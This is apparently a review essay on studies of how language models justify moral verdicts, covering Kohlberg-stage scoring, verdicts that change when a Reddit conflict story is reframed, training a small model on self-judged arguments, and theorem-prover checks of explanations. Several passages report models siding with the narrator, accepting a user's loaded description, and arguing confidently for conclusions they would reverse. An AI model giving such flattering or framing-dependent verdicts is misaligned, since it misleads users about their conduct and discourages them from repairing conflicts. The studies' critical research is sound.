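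It is doubtful that a choice itself has a stage, though, because Kohlberg assigned stages to the reasons people gave, and someone can argue from principle for or against stealing the drug. One of the paper's charts treats breaking a rule as the principled action. In the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth, nearly all the models followed the rule. A model could defend that choice by citing the patient's right to know, a highly principled argument, and the chart would still make its choice appear inconsistent with its reasoning.

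The comparison with people is shaky too. Models don't grow up as children do, so there is no particular reason to expect their answers to be spread over the stages as people's are. Kasat and colleagues treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign that the models don't respond to the problem, but a moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas. They admit that their argument may be circular, since companies train models to produce the kind of language that Kohlberg's highest stages describe. The models that sorted the answers into stages had similar training.

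The paper's numbers also conflict. Its measure of how far the models differ from people ranges from 0.20 to 0.76 in one caption, but is above 0.60 for every model in another. A table assigns 10 percent of all answers to stage 4, but a chart shows such answers from only two models, at about 11 percent each, which would be less than 2 percent of the total. These problems probably don't undermine the finding that models write in a lofty style, but the finding that their reasons don't match their choices needs a better test. Kasat and colleagues suggest using dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct action.

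### The same conduct, a different verdict

If a stated reason really supports a verdict, the verdict shouldn't change when the facts behind the reason stay the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts without changing the basic conflict. A separate experiment changed the instructions but not the wording of the posts.

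| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A small detail, such as one sentence removed | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence added | 10.8% |
| The story retold from another viewpoint or in more neutral terms | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation | 22.5% |
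| The model gave free advice, with no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Small edits made no more difference than asking again, as one would hope. Retelling the story made much more. In one post, a man says he questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he had been wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek thought he should have respected her autonomy.

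The models' reasons were about how the man had treated his girlfriend, which was the same in both versions. The added sentence may justify judging him differently, if a man who sees no possible fault in himself deserves less sympathy, but the models didn't give that reason. He would learn from the second answer that he had interfered too much, but not that the models had excused the same interference when he sounded less sure of himself.

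Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the task matters more than how the story is told. The table partly supports this, but the last three rows come from a smaller sample in which half the cases had originally ended with blame for both people or neither. Such verdicts are the least stable, so the sample probably raised the figures. The last row is also uncertain because a model had to infer the verdict from each piece of free-form advice, and when two people did the same for 100 responses, they agreed on only 66 percent.

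Still, a developer wouldn't expect the order of the instructions to change whom a model blames. When models were asked for the explanation before the verdict, verdicts of shared blame or no blame rose from 15.2 to 20.5 percent. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2 percent of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2 percent when they gave free-form advice. People who consult a chatbot about a quarrel normally get free-form advice, so a test with fixed verdicts may be a poor guide to what they will be told.

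Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking on the smaller sample, and 19.4 percent of the verdicts changed. Verdicts tended to be less stable when a model checked its own conclusion while reasoning. This is probably because models check more when a case is close, since different models tended to check their conclusions on the same cases. These models are now old, and the study provides no figures for their successors.

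### What happens when a model learns to argue well

One way to improve the reasons models give is to reward good arguments during training. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this with Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that in each one the person could fulfil either duty but not both. The model argued each case from five standpoints, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism.

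For each case and standpoint, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged them. It compared all 28 pairs, each in both orders, because a model may prefer whichever argument comes first. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons received a larger reward.

The model was a passable judge of arguments that people had already rated. It chose the one people preferred in 78.5 percent of the pairs it could decide, but left a third of all pairs undecided. After training, it left nearly half undecided, and its accuracy was unchanged on the pairs it decided both times.

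The training changed how the model argued. It used "must" and "should" more often and spent fewer words on concessions such as "although" and "even if". Tests on other material gave mixed results:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice avoids a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
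| Model accepts the user's description of the problem without question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The third row covers conflicts that were presented to the model from each person's side. In almost half of them, both people received a verdict that they were in the right, and training the model to argue better made almost no difference. The fourth row covers questions like "How do I tell my selfish sister that she can't come to my wedding?" A response that accepts this description helps with the wording and doesn't address whether the sister is selfish. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that this is linked to the firmer verdicts, because a model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs a premise, and the user's question supplies the nearest one.

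Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, made the original model even more consistent. Only 2.1 percent of its verdicts changed when the options swapped places. It also sided with the narrator less often, in 26.8 percent of cases. But it accepted the user's description without question in 29 percent of cases, up from 5.2 percent.

This is a warning for anyone who wants to use a test like that of Henselmans and colleagues as a training target. Their judges gave lower scores to defences that hedged. A developer could raise the scores by training a model to hedge less, but the model might then give the same bad advice with more confidence. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once. A larger model, or a judge that doesn't share the model's weaknesses, might do better.

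### Checking an explanation with a theorem prover

A theorem prover doesn't care how confident an argument sounds. The system in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* uses one to check whether a verdict follows from a model's explanation. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the facts, the explanation and the verdict into formulas.
2. Software checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict each other.
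3. A theorem prover called Isabelle/HOL tries to derive the verdict.
4. If it can't, the language model receives the step that failed and rewrites the explanation. It may do this up to three times.

The researchers' choice of logic affects which steps need spelling out. For example, it seems obvious that a doctor who is obliged to give a treatment is also permitted to give it. The deontic logic KD includes this principle, but in first-order logic, the general-purpose logic of "all" and "some", someone has to add it as a separate premise. The researchers also tried Åqvist's system E and a logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which distinguishes what ideally ought to happen from what ought to happen once someone has violated a duty.

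They tested GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model on 103 examples. Just under half involved patterns typical of bioethics, such as a conflict between two reasons, and the rest more general reasoning. The best combination, GPT-4o with KD, produced a valid explanation for 80 of the examples, or about 78 percent. KD also needed the fewest rewrites. First-order logic did better on common-sense reasoning, and the language models made fewer errors writing its formulas, but it validated fewer explanations overall.

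The 80 successes include explanations that passed only after rewriting, so they don't show how often a model's *first* explanation was valid. Rewriting can also make the task too easy, because the model can add a rule that comes close to assuming the verdict. In one example, a patient with a high fever is too confused to make decisions and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. GPT-4o had to complete an explanation of why the doctor ought to treat him. The prover couldn't derive "you ought to treat" from "there is a reason to treat". Under KD, GPT-4o made the proof work by adding a rule that if the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts, you ought to treat.

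Under first-order logic, GPT-4o instead added an exception: a refusal normally counts against treatment, unless the patient lacks mental competence. A doctor would find this more informative because she can check whether the patient is competent.

It would be useful to give the system *wrong* verdicts and count how many it could prove after three rewrites. If it could justify withholding the treatment as easily as giving it, a successful proof would mean very little. Someone also has to check the translation, since a formula can be valid without meaning what the original sentence meant. Newer models may write better formulas than the two in this study, but they would still need both checks.

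### Legal reasons

None of these studies had lawyers grade a model's reasons. The closest any came was the experts' review of the rules that ChatGPT drafted from the GDPR. The mistaken explanation in the Dutch insolvency study is a good reason to have lawyers grade reasons, since someone who checked only the system's final verdicts would have missed it.

Someone grading a model's legal justification would need to give several marks. The model might cite the right article and get the facts right, but misread one word of the article and draw a conclusion that follows logically from the misreading. A single mark for "reasoning" would hide where the error was, and the person affected needs to know that to object.

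### Can readers tell a good justification from a bad one?

People may not be able to recognise bad justifications, which would make those justifications more harmful. In a 2024 experiment by Garcia and colleagues, cited by Kasat and colleagues, people preferred language models' moral judgments to those of other people, and were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research in which some users rated a model's moral advice as at least as trustworthy as a human adviser's. Those ratings might be deserved, but they depend on how the advice reads, and a model can write just as fluently for a verdict that it would have reversed if the story had been told in the third person.

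In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, leading AI systems were more persuasive in live exchanges than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to do well. Henselmans and colleagues cite this study and warn that such persuasiveness could make invalid justifications hard to spot. Good arguments ought to persuade, so being persuasive isn't the same as being misleading. But if a system could have argued just as convincingly for the other side, a person who finds its answer convincing has little evidence that it is sound. The training in *Consistency Is Not Validity* taught a model to argue from any of five ethical standpoints in the same confident style.

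Experts also don't agree closely on what makes an argument good. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a collection of arguments that three specialists had scored. Agreement between any two of the specialists ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ordinary readers are at a further disadvantage because they usually see only one argument, without a rival to compare it with.

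How readers act after a flattering answer may matter more than how they rate it. According to research by Cheng and colleagues, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite, a single conversation with a model that sides with the user makes people less willing to repair a conflict. If one chatbot told the man who questioned his girlfriend's tea that he had done nothing wrong, and another told her the same about herself, both would have a justification and little reason to apologise.
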